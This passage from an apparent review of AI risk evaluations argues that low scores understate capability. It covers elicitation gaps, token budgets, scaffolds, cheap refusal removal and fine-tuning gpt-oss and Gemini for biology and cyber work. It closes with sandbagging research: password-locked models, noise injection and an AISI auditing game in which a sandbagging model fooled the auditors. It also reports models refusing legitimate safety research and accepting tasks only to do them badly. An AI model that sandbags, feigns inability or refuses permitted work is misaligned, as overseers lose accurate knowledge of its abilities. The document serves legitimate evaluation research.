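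Researchers have to test bio-foundation models with tasks suited to what these models do. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) has a model rank mutations by their predicted effect and uses Spearman's rank correlation to compare that order with laboratory measurements. To test whether the model has information about virulence, the paper compares the model's predictions with the measured lethal dose.

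At least one developer has written this distinction into its safety policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a framework that tests models trained on DNA, proteins or chemical molecules on predicting and simulating biological interactions, and tests language models on questions from sets such as LAB-Bench. The reviewers gave the framework only partial credit because it did not specify which scores would trigger safeguards.

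Specialised tests can mislead too. A model may do well on some sequence benchmarks by using simple statistical features, such as the length of a sequence or the proportions of its chemical letters, without understanding much biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends checking whether performance collapses when testers control for these features. It adds that success on a computer may not carry over to the laboratory.

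The same review also reports results from SPIKE-Bench, a benchmark for language models that can write protein sequences. How often a model refused requests was a poor guide to how risky its sequences were. A developer that tests such a model only through conversation could therefore misjudge what it can design.

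## How far prompting, tools and computing time raise a low score

Even a test of the right skill measures a model only under the conditions the tester chose. In the accounts example, better instructions and a way to look up suppliers raised the model's score from 58 to 71 without any retraining. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a tester obtained and the score a determined user could obtain. Any paying user can try to close part of it without changing the model's weights, in several ways:

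- Write a better prompt, which might state the goal more clearly, include a few solved examples or ask the model to work step by step.
- Connect tools. A model with a search engine can look up facts it never learned, and a model that can run code can check its own sums.
- Build a better scaffold. The simplest kind, ReAct, lets the model take an action, shows it the result and repeats. More elaborate ones divide the work between a planner, a worker and a reviewer.
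- Pay for longer reasoning. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a larger token budget leaves more room to plan and correct mistakes.
- Run the model many times and keep the best answer.
- Combine models, for example by having one propose solutions and another choose among them.

### Early evidence

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put gains like these on a common scale. Suppose that a model trained with an amount of compute C does as well with some technique as a model trained with C′ does without it. The technique's "compute-equivalent gain" is then C′/C. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Four of them leave the model's weights alone:

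| Technique | Equivalent increase in training compute | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26-fold on one set of language tests, less on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9-fold on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| An agent that hands tasks to copies of itself and learns from mistakes | More than 10-fold on a programming benchmark | About 80 times |
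| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26-fold on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |

California's compute floor is ten times the EU's, so a tenfold gain would make a model at the EU's floor perform like one at California's, at least on that benchmark. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains also often apply only to some tasks, whereas extra training tends to help with all of them. Developers have since trained their models to reason step by step, so a current model's ordinary score already includes some of this improvement.

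In June 2024, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, gave a clearer demonstration. Every model had done badly on Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2, and Meta had concluded that models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024) thought the test was unrealistically hard, because it showed the model a whole program and required an answer with no reasoning. Their system, Naptime, let the model reason at length, browse the code, run scripts and watch the program in a debugger. It checked answers automatically and allowed up to 20 separate attempts. The table gives scores, out of 1, on tests involving a common type of memory error.

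| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

Meta had reported 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo, so the improvement was twentyfold. The two weaker models gained much less, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did hardly better with the tools than with 20 attempts at the original prompt. But the prompt had not mentioned that the task involved exploiting a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence to explain this, Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 0.26 to 0.72. Its low score was partly due to a poor prompt, but a tester who had stopped at 0.26 would have attributed it to a lack of ability.

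On a harder group of tests, the best score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, though some of the tests had an easy solution that Meta had not intended. With that loophole closed, the best score was 0.58. Glazunov and Brand also cautioned that such tests always contain a flaw to find, while much of real security research is working out where to look.

Testers don't always find so much room for improvement. METR (2024) measured agents on a mixture of fairly easy tasks and found that OpenAI's post-training had raised GPT-4's performance by 26 percentage points. METR tried to add to this with better prompts, tools and extra computing time, but these had a smaller effect.

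### What larger token budgets add

The most thorough recent measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models far more tokens than published tests usually allow, summarised earlier work when it grew too long for the model to hold, and let models submit answers repeatedly. They kept the methods simple on purpose, so a determined user could probably do better. Six leading models took five general benchmarks:

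| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work in a computer terminal) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

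The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only twelve problems. The gains in software are small partly because testers already use large token budgets there. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%.

Larger token budgets substantially raise models' scores on cyberattack tasks. AISI tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag challenges, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that about 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. A run with the full budget cost about $10 on average and at most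 $60, which most users could afford.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a cap on tokens rules out the longest tasks first. AISI found that a job that takes a skilled person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, while an hour's work takes millions. No model completed AISI's simulated attack on a network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. At an 80% success rate, the best current models can complete cyber tasks of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and of about 14 hours with 50 million.

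AISI used the lower figure in its tracking of cyber progress, and acknowledges that this cap and a simple scaffold understate what models can do. It kept the cap because, without it, success rates were too high to calculate a task length. The resulting scores are a sensible way to compare models over time, but a developer should not treat them as an upper limit when deciding whether to skip a test.

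A developer can check cheaply whether its own budget was too small. McFadyen and colleagues calculate how fast the score is still rising at the end of a run:

g = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

They treat growth of less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens as nearly flat. If a model scores 20% at half the budget and 23% at the full budget, g is about 10, so another tenfold increase might add ten points if growth continued at that rate, though it usually slows eventually. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens on four benchmarks. All four kept improving, but beyond a certain point extending a run had no lasting advantage over starting new ones.

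### How much the scaffold matters

In February 2026, METR (2026) compared its own simple scaffolds with two commercial products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which each company has tuned for its own models. Neither product clearly outperformed METR's scaffolds. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of resampled versions of the data, and Codex did so in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result. METR noted that these products are mostly meant for working with a person, whereas its tasks required the model to work alone.

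*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger differences when it tested five models on general-assistant tasks, using three scaffolds for each model. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points across scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's varied by only 6. The 28-point figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault; counting those as failures reduces it to 14. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so the scaffold itself may not explain the whole difference. Starace ran the models with their reasoning modes switched off.

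These results are compatible if a competent scaffold captures most of the possible gain and a poor one misses much of it. If a company has spent months building a scaffold for its flagship model, outsiders may be unlikely to raise the score much further with their own. There is less reason to assume this when a company runs a small model once through a default setup because it expects the model to be excused from the risk test.

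In Starace's experiment, one model played all the roles in each scaffold, so the results don't show what a user could achieve by combining several models. A user might have a strong model plan the harmless parts of a project and give a weaker one only the steps that the strong model refuses. The weak model would then need much less ability than if it worked alone. A risk test that examines each model separately does not measure what the models can do together.

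### Why zero successes prove little

Suppose that a tester gives a model 60 attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. If its true success rate on each attempt is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The true rate may well be zero, but 60 failures cannot rule out a rate of nearly 5%. At that rate, a user who makes 100 attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.049)^100, or about 99%. Ruling out success by a persistent user takes far more failures:

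| Failures in a row, with no success | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

At AISI's average of $10 a run, the user's 100 attempts would cost $1,000. A tester would have to spend more than $58,000 on one task to record the 5,840 failures in the last row. Testers usually make far fewer attempts than that. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times under each set of conditions, and a model that fails all five runs could still have a success rate of 45% on that task.

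The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. If a model fails because of the same error every time, 100 attempts will go much like the first. A tester can reduce the uncertainty with less effort by studying how the model fails, or by giving it easier versions of the task, than by collecting thousands of failures.

### When repeated attempts help a user

A user benefits from 100 attempts only if they can recognise the one that worked. In programming this is often easy, because the software either passes its tests or doesn't. METR (2026) reports in a July note on measuring ability that the programming system AlphaCode solved almost nothing at the first attempt, over 15% of problems with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. METR also cites 2024 research on tasks that software cannot check, where taking the most common answer or having another model rate the answers stopped helping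 after several hundred attempts.

*Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) found something similar on recent models. In several settings, accuracy levelled off or fluctuated as the number of votes grew, but it rose more steadily with a method that checked individual claims within each answer.

Feedback during the work can raise a score more than extra attempts do. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fifteen hard coding tasks. With separate attempts, the model solved 80% on a budget of 1,000 tokens and did no better with 5,000. When it could see the results of its work and revise it, its success rate rose from 58% with 1,000 tokens to 93% with 5,000 and nearly 100% with 20,000. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that resubmitting answers added 25.2 points if the model learned whether each one was right, but only 9.3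 if it did not.

Splitting a fixed token budget into ten separate runs raised the HealthBench success rate from 50% to 78%, but a task counted as solved if any of the ten answers was good enough. Someone asking for medical advice would have to know which answer to trust. Working on its own, a model on this benchmark often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

A low success rate is less reassuring for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Someone attacking software on their own computer can see at once whether an attempt has worked, and loses little if it hasn't. Someone following a laboratory procedure may need days to discover that the model's answer was wrong, and a novice may never find out why. But a failed cyberattack on a live network can alert its defenders.

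### Whether missing knowledge limits the gain

Defenders of exemptions can reply that no prompt or scaffold will help a model that lacks the underlying knowledge. HealthBench supports this argument, since all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens, even when given more. If making a pathogen depends on facts that a weak model never learned, longer reasoning won't supply them.

But Humanity's Last Exam also tests expert knowledge, and scores there rose by 8.3 points with larger budgets even when the models got no feedback. McFadyen and colleagues concede that the HealthBench result may have come from their grading or scaffold rather than from a lack of knowledge. The models took both benchmarks without tools, so neither result shows what a search engine would add.

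Search only partly answers the defenders, though. A novice could often have found the same facts online without the model, so the model adds little to the danger by finding them unless it is much better at searching or at putting the pieces together. The defenders' reply is therefore fairly strong for specialised laboratory knowledge. It is weak for cyberattacks, where tokens and tools clearly help and the model can learn what it needs by trial and error. It also applies only while the weights stay fixed, because fine-tuning can add knowledge.

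### Whether weak models gain less than strong ones

On hard tasks, weaker models usually gain less from prompting, tools and computing time. AISI found that older models gained less from large computing budgets, and on its 20-hour network attack the oldest of five models stalled early. Davidson and colleagues had already noticed that many techniques work only once a model is large enough. For example, a scaffold with many tools helps little if the model can't use them reliably.

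On easier tasks, the weaker model can gain more. Scores for Anthropic's small Haiku model varied by 23 points on these tasks, compared with 4 to 13 for the three flagships. On the harder tasks, Opus gained the most among Anthropic's models in the data without the software fault, which contradicted Starace's prediction that the strongest models would depend least on their scaffolds. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models benefited less from separate attempts because they solved more tasks on the first.

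The dangerous tasks are mostly long and hard, so this evidence favours exempting a model that is weak enough. It is less informative about the models that developers actually exempt. The six models in AISI's main experiment were all leading models when they came out, so it compared old flagships with new ones, not flagships with smaller models from the same family. And a model like Gemini 3.6 Flash is not weak in the relevant sense, because Google exempted it by comparing it with a model that it outperformed at agent tasks.

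A small token budget can also undermine exemptions based on comparing a new model with a reference model. If the new model makes better use of tokens, the two may score the same on a small budget while the new model scores higher on a large one. The EU's "similarly safe or safer" clause calls for scores on light benchmarks, which may be too short to show the difference.

### Published research on older models

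A developer might also point to academic papers that found AI bad at some task. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. It used Epoch AI's index of general capability to compare the best model in each paper with the best one available when its researchers ran their tests. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year.

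The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text stated when testing took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and whose model had a score on the index, the median gap was just 3.52 points. Papers that give dates may be more careful in other ways, so the true gap across all papers could lie between 3.52 points and the estimate that includes assumed dates.

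The papers reported test conditions poorly. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode disclosed whether it was on, and only 5.6% of those on models that can use tools disclosed whether the model had any. About half of all abstracts still drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model tested.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun the tests on better models, so they have not shown that the papers' findings were wrong. They had expected papers with negative conclusions to use models further behind the frontier, but found no clear sign of this. The papers also cover ordinary professional tasks, not weapons or sabotage. Still, a paper showing that "AI" failed at a laboratory task is poor evidence for exempting a new model from a risk test if the researchers used an old model without tools.

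### Who tries harder

Google acknowledges in its Frontier Safety Framework that others "may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than it puts into assessing risk, and concludes that its evaluations must be conservative. It makes an exception for automated AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google does. For that risk, it may also consider its own progress in speeding up the research. This exception is reasonable for a company of Google's size, but not for a small developer, because larger companies would have the money and motive to get more out of the small developer's model.

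Outside evaluators face the same difficulty and often know less about the model. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, many of its checks relied on OpenAI's assurances that METR had not missed any elicitation technique.

In its full assessments, Google uses suitable scaffolds and computing time to try to account for what outsiders could do to improve a model's performance. But a later version excused from full assessment may not be tested this way, so the safety margin left from the last full test has to cover any improvement outsiders can make to that version.

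## How far fine-tuning raises a low score

Almost anyone can write a better prompt or connect a search engine, but fewer people can fine-tune a model. The largest group is users of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. These users can train the model on their own computers with any data, and the developer will probably never know. A thief who copies the weights of a private model can do the same. Developers tend to reserve their strongest protection against theft for models that have reached a capability threshold, so a model exempted from the risk test may also be easier to steal.

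Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, training a copy of their model on a customer's examples without handing over the weights. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning with auditing agents*, point out that customers can use this service to get around a model's safeguards, sometimes with examples that are not openly harmful. But the company can inspect the examples and test the new copy before the customer uses it. Egler and colleagues built an AI auditor that can detect harmful fine-tuning at that stage.

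Evidence about fine-tuning therefore matters most for open-weight releases. It matters less for a model that users can fine-tune only through a well-monitored service, and hardly at all for one they can only prompt, unless someone steals the weights or the developer later publishes them.

### Removing refusals and teaching new skills

Fine-tuning can raise a low score by stopping the model from refusing, which reveals an ability it already had, or by teaching it something it could not do before.

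OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, on a set of long questions about creating biological threats. Human experts scored about 20%. The released model scored zero, but only because it refused to answer. After OpenAI fine-tuned it, the model scored higher than the experts.

Removing refusals takes few resources, and people routinely publish "uncensored" versions of open-weight models, so a developer should assume someone will do it. Teaching a model a new skill takes good data, expertise and computing power, and the gain depends on who does the training and how capable the model was to begin with.

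### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers tried to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker they had in mind, who has technical skill, strong training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

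They trained the model in three ways, mainly with reinforcement learning:

- To remove refusals, they rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general scientific ability.
- For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it questions from public and private datasets. They added practice at finding errors in laboratory procedures, where it was furthest behind human experts.
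- For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with a terminal and a browser.

They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold in both domains. In biology they also compared them with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

Fine-tuning substantially improved the biology scores, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could browse the web. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. It was still poor at correcting laboratory procedures, scoring below both the experts' baseline of 54% and the median expert's 42%.

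The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level challenges slightly, but by no more than chance could explain, and they stayed below o3's. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training couldn't help by removing refusals. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early on a promising approach. Other methods, including training on a stronger model's successful attempts, added at most four percentage points. Retrying would have helped more. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would solve 75% of the professional set with 367 attempts at each challenge. An attacker could retry that often when searching public code for flaws, but would probably be noticed doing so on a live network.

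In the cyber testing, every model, including o3, scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints. This part of the testing was therefore too hard to show whether fine-tuning brought the model closer to success.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either domain, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). This is probably the best public example of a low rating that did not change after a serious attempt to overturn it. The people who fine-tuned the model knew it better than any outsider could, and they used the same training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

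### How close the biology result was

The conclusion is less secure in biology than in cybersecurity. METR (2025), which reviewed the methods before release, described o3 as close to the High threshold. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but the one on laboratory procedures. In separate tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3. The case that gpt-oss was below High therefore depended heavily on its weakness at correcting procedures.

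Outsiders can't tell how wide the margin was, because OpenAI has not published the scores that would count as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of METR's six most urgent recommendations and had only partly addressed the sixth, which was about clear criteria. METR's review was also narrow, because OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could implement within 14 business days. OpenAI also had the right to approve the published review.

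Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training sets were fairly small, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and their scaffolds were simple. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biological material out of the original training data, and an attacker might put it back. But they also found that gpt-oss matched o4-mini in biology despite training on about half as much biological text, so adding more of it may not bring quick gains. That comparison concerns biology texts in general, though, so it doesn't show what the most dangerous documents would add.

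OpenAI fine-tuned only the larger of its two new models, so the case for gpt-oss-20b, which has about a sixth as many parameters, relies on a comparison with the larger one. This is a good example of such a comparison because the larger model stayed below the threshold for lack of capability, even without refusals, and OpenAI was giving the public the same access to both. The smaller model also did worse on most tests that depend on knowledge, such as GPQA, where it scored 71.5% against the larger model's 80.1%.

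OpenAI's second argument for releasing the weights was that an attacker would gain little from them, because on most of the biology tests at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those competitors, so they probably underestimated what attackers already had. They also warn against relying on this argument alone, because a series of releases could together reach the High threshold even if each added only a little.

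### Whether small models have less to reveal

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured what removing refusals does to models of different sizes. They tested five from Meta's Llama-3 family, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. For each one they calculated

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × share of dangerous requests answered

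The "safety gap" is the difference in this number before and after they removed the safeguards.

On WMDP's biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while versions with their safeguards removed complied with up to 95%. If removing safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest Llama, the score (accuracy multiplied by compliance) rises from 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest. A tester who examined only the released versions would find the two about equally harmless and miss nearly all of the gap that appears without safeguards.

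The gap widened with size in both families, which partly supports excusing small models. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy on WMDP, so it revealed knowledge the model already had and added none. A small model knows less, so it has less to reveal when its refusals fail. Fine-tuning away the refusals also typically made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with more damage in smaller models. But another technique, which edits the weights without training, removed refusals while barely affecting quality, so a developer can't count on this damage for protection.

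The support is only partial, because the smallest Llama's 55% is well above the 25% that guessing would give. The stripped models complied with most requests, so the gap largely reflects differences in WMDP accuracy. The study therefore adds little to the earlier evidence that models that are weaker overall have less knowledge of weapons. It also included no attempt to teach the models anything new.

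Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Two model families are too few to establish a general pattern, and models with safeguards designed to resist tampering might behave differently. Their measure is also rough because it combines willingness to answer dangerous questions with accuracy on mostly harmless ones. It would overstate the danger of a model that is less accurate on the dangerous questions.

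### Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber

Google has shown that specialised training can improve a model much more than it improved gpt-oss. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) describes a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash that Google fine-tuned to find, confirm and repair software flaws. Google had excused the ordinary 3.5 Flash from a full assessment two months earlier.

Google's Big Sleep team tested the new model on serious flaws in complex software such as the Chrome and Safari browsers. With one attempt per task, it "significantly surpassed" both 3.5 Flash and the newer 3.6 Flash. Google ran this test without safety guardrails, so refusals should not explain the result, provided the ordinary models also ran without them. Each model then had the same number of runs on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The specialised model found 55 distinct, confirmed flaws, 17% more than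 the 47 found by ordinary 3.5 Flash, the model it came from. Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. Ten of the 55 were flaws that neither of the other models found.

The model's best-known result is weaker evidence of the effect of fine-tuning. It scored 83.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark of real software flaws, close to the 85.6% of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5-Cyber, The Decoder reported. Google let its security agent call the model up to five times for each report, so the score is partly due to the scaffold and the extra attempts.

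Cyber training helped Gemini more than gpt-oss, likely for several reasons. Google could draw on a database of over 700,000 flaws in open-source software and more than ten years of results from its automated bug-finding service, whereas Wallace and colleagues had 264 challenges. Gemini 3.5 Flash was also a newer model and a strong agent, while gpt-oss kept failing for reasons unrelated to security. Specialised training may add little until a model can manage a long task, and then add a lot. If so, the gpt-oss result is a poor guide to newer models, including small ones.

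The tests also measured different skills, since most of Google's published results are about finding and repairing flaws, not exploiting them. But Popa and Flynn report that in one two-hour project, the specialised model wrote a completely reliable exploit that got past standard defences. Google initially limited access to governments and trusted partners.

Plumb (2026) reported in *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents* that the September successor, 3.8 Flash Cyber, raised the CyberGym score to 86.2%. The model shares a core with the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* credits that core's coding and reasoning gains partly to "rigorous training in the highly demanding domain of cybersecurity".

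This weakens the case for Google's exemption of the ordinary 3.8 Flash, which it had judged not materially better than 3.7 Flash in any risk domain. Better coding does not necessarily make a model a materially better attacker, and Google says it prioritized repairing flaws over exploiting them. But general scores and a comparison with the model's predecessor are weak grounds for skipping a cyber test when the developer has trained the model's core on security work.

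### Fine-tuning before an open release

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should fine-tune the model before excusing it from a risk test. At a minimum, it should remove the refusals and rerun the screen. Most small companies can do this, since Dombrowski and colleagues published free software that removes refusals from models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a single machine with eight high-end chips. The developer should then train the model on the dangerous skill, or a harmless stand-in for it, and record the two results separately. If removing refusals accounts for the whole increase, the model already had the ability. If the score is still rising when training ends, the tester has stopped too soon.

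The fine-tuning effort should match what a plausible user would spend. OpenAI's assumption of an attacker with a seven-figure budget is sensible for a model near the open-weight frontier. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, so at an assumed $2 an hour, a million dollars would buy about a quarter of the computing used to train it. A smaller budget is reasonable for a weaker model, because an attacker with a million dollars would start from the best open-weight model available. The people likely to choose a weaker model have less money or need something that runs on an ordinary computer.

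This reasoning overlooks users who mean no harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains an open-weight model extensively and then publishes the new weights. A malicious novice could then download the improved model for free. OpenAI left this case out of its study, though it seems at least as likely as an attacker spending millions. EU law might not cover it either, because the threshold for modified models is a third of the original compute. For gpt-oss-120b, the start-up could spend roughly $1.4 million before reaching that threshold, at the same assumed price. The original developer should therefore base its budget on the most that anyone is likely to spend on a model they then share.

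Attackers can also fine-tune a weak model on a stronger model's outputs. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team that included Anthropic researchers, found that this closed about 40% of the gap between open-weight models and an unrestricted frontier model in hazardous chemistry.

OpenAI acknowledges that once a model's weights are public, the developer can't add safeguards or revoke access. The developer's safety margin therefore also has to cover fine-tuning methods and data that didn't exist when it tested the model.

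## Whether a low score can hide a capability

A low score can understate a model's ability for three reasons: the test is faulty, the model refuses to answer, or the model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on questions about biological threats that it could answer, because it refused to. A tester who looks only at the final score can't tell any of these three problems from real inability.

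### Faults in the test

Broken software can greatly distort results. In Starace's comparison of scaffolds, counting attempts spoiled by a software fault as failures halved the largest difference.

Marking can also be inaccurate, as Anthropic suspects it was in Mythos Preview's DNA-screening test. *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which about 17% of the answers marked wrong for each of two models were correct.

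A model can also score low because it runs out of time or tokens. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) left out a tic-tac-toe test for two models because the models hit the time limit so often that their scores could differ significantly between computers. On a long task such as AISI's simulated network attack, a tester who set too small a token budget would record only failures.

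Testers usually find errors that lowered a model's score by reading transcripts, the full records of what the model did during a test. A crashed tool or a correct answer marked wrong is often obvious in a transcript. Transcripts of agent tasks can be very long, and AISI has released an open-source tool, Transect, to help evaluators follow them. But a developer that hopes to exempt a model from a risk test has little reason to look for these errors.

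### Refusals that look like inability

Models sometimes refuse harmless work. AISI told Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused some requests to help with AI safety research. Anthropic then wrote a set of reasonable requests of this kind and found that its 4.5 models refused about 60% of them, compared with 14% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone who used those requests to measure research ability and counted refusals as failures would have badly underrated the 4.5 models.

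The usual remedy is to test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer trains without the safeguards that make a model refuse. On three tests of weapons-related skills for Opus 4.6, later versions of the model scored lower than earlier ones because they often refused, but the helpful-only version did not refuse and scored highly.

Taylor and colleagues warn that if a developer trains away only open refusals, the model may learn to accept a request and then do the work badly. The transcripts would contain no refusals, and the score would still be too low.

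### Early experiments on sandbagging

A model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, because a high score on a dangerous task would lead its developer to restrict it. Researchers have mostly studied this behaviour by instructing or training models to do it.

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues found that leading models could do worse on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general performance, according to the summary in Cacioli's *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). A screen for a dangerous skill would miss such a model, because the model would look weak only on the score used to decide whether to test it further.

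*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) examines whether testers can recover a hidden skill. The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to restore the skill by fine-tuning the models without the password.

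On tasks that require long answers, such as programming, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a single letter carries little information. Demonstrations that were often wrong recovered less, however many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning could recover most of the performance if the researchers had fairly good examples to start from and could recognise a good answer.

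Another promising way to detect sandbagging is to make small random changes to a model's weights. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (December 2024) reported that this could improve a sandbagging model's score, and called such an improvement a reliable sign of sandbagging.

### The UK's auditing game

AISI gave many of these methods a harder test in 2025. Taylor and colleagues describe a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were honest, and the blue team had to work out which were which. For comparison, the blue team also had a small model known to be honest, Llama-3.1-8B.

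The red team made both sandbaggers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and trained them to imitate the small one unless they received a password. It also gave some models odd but harmless habits to mislead the blue team. The blue team first assessed the models without training them, then assessed them again with training allowed.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate that it was sandbagging, without training | With training |
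|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of the small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

These percentages are probably exaggerated, because the rules required the blue team to give every sandbagger at least 90% and every honest model at most 50%.

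In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It was right only about Oak. It said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was a sandbagger. Cedar's mistakes looked just like those of a weaker model, so the transcripts contained nothing suspicious.

Prompting misled the team because honest models also improved, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task. The team had more success with probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes correctly flagged Cedar on many tasks, but double negatives also triggered them, and the team did not trust them enough to act on the warning.

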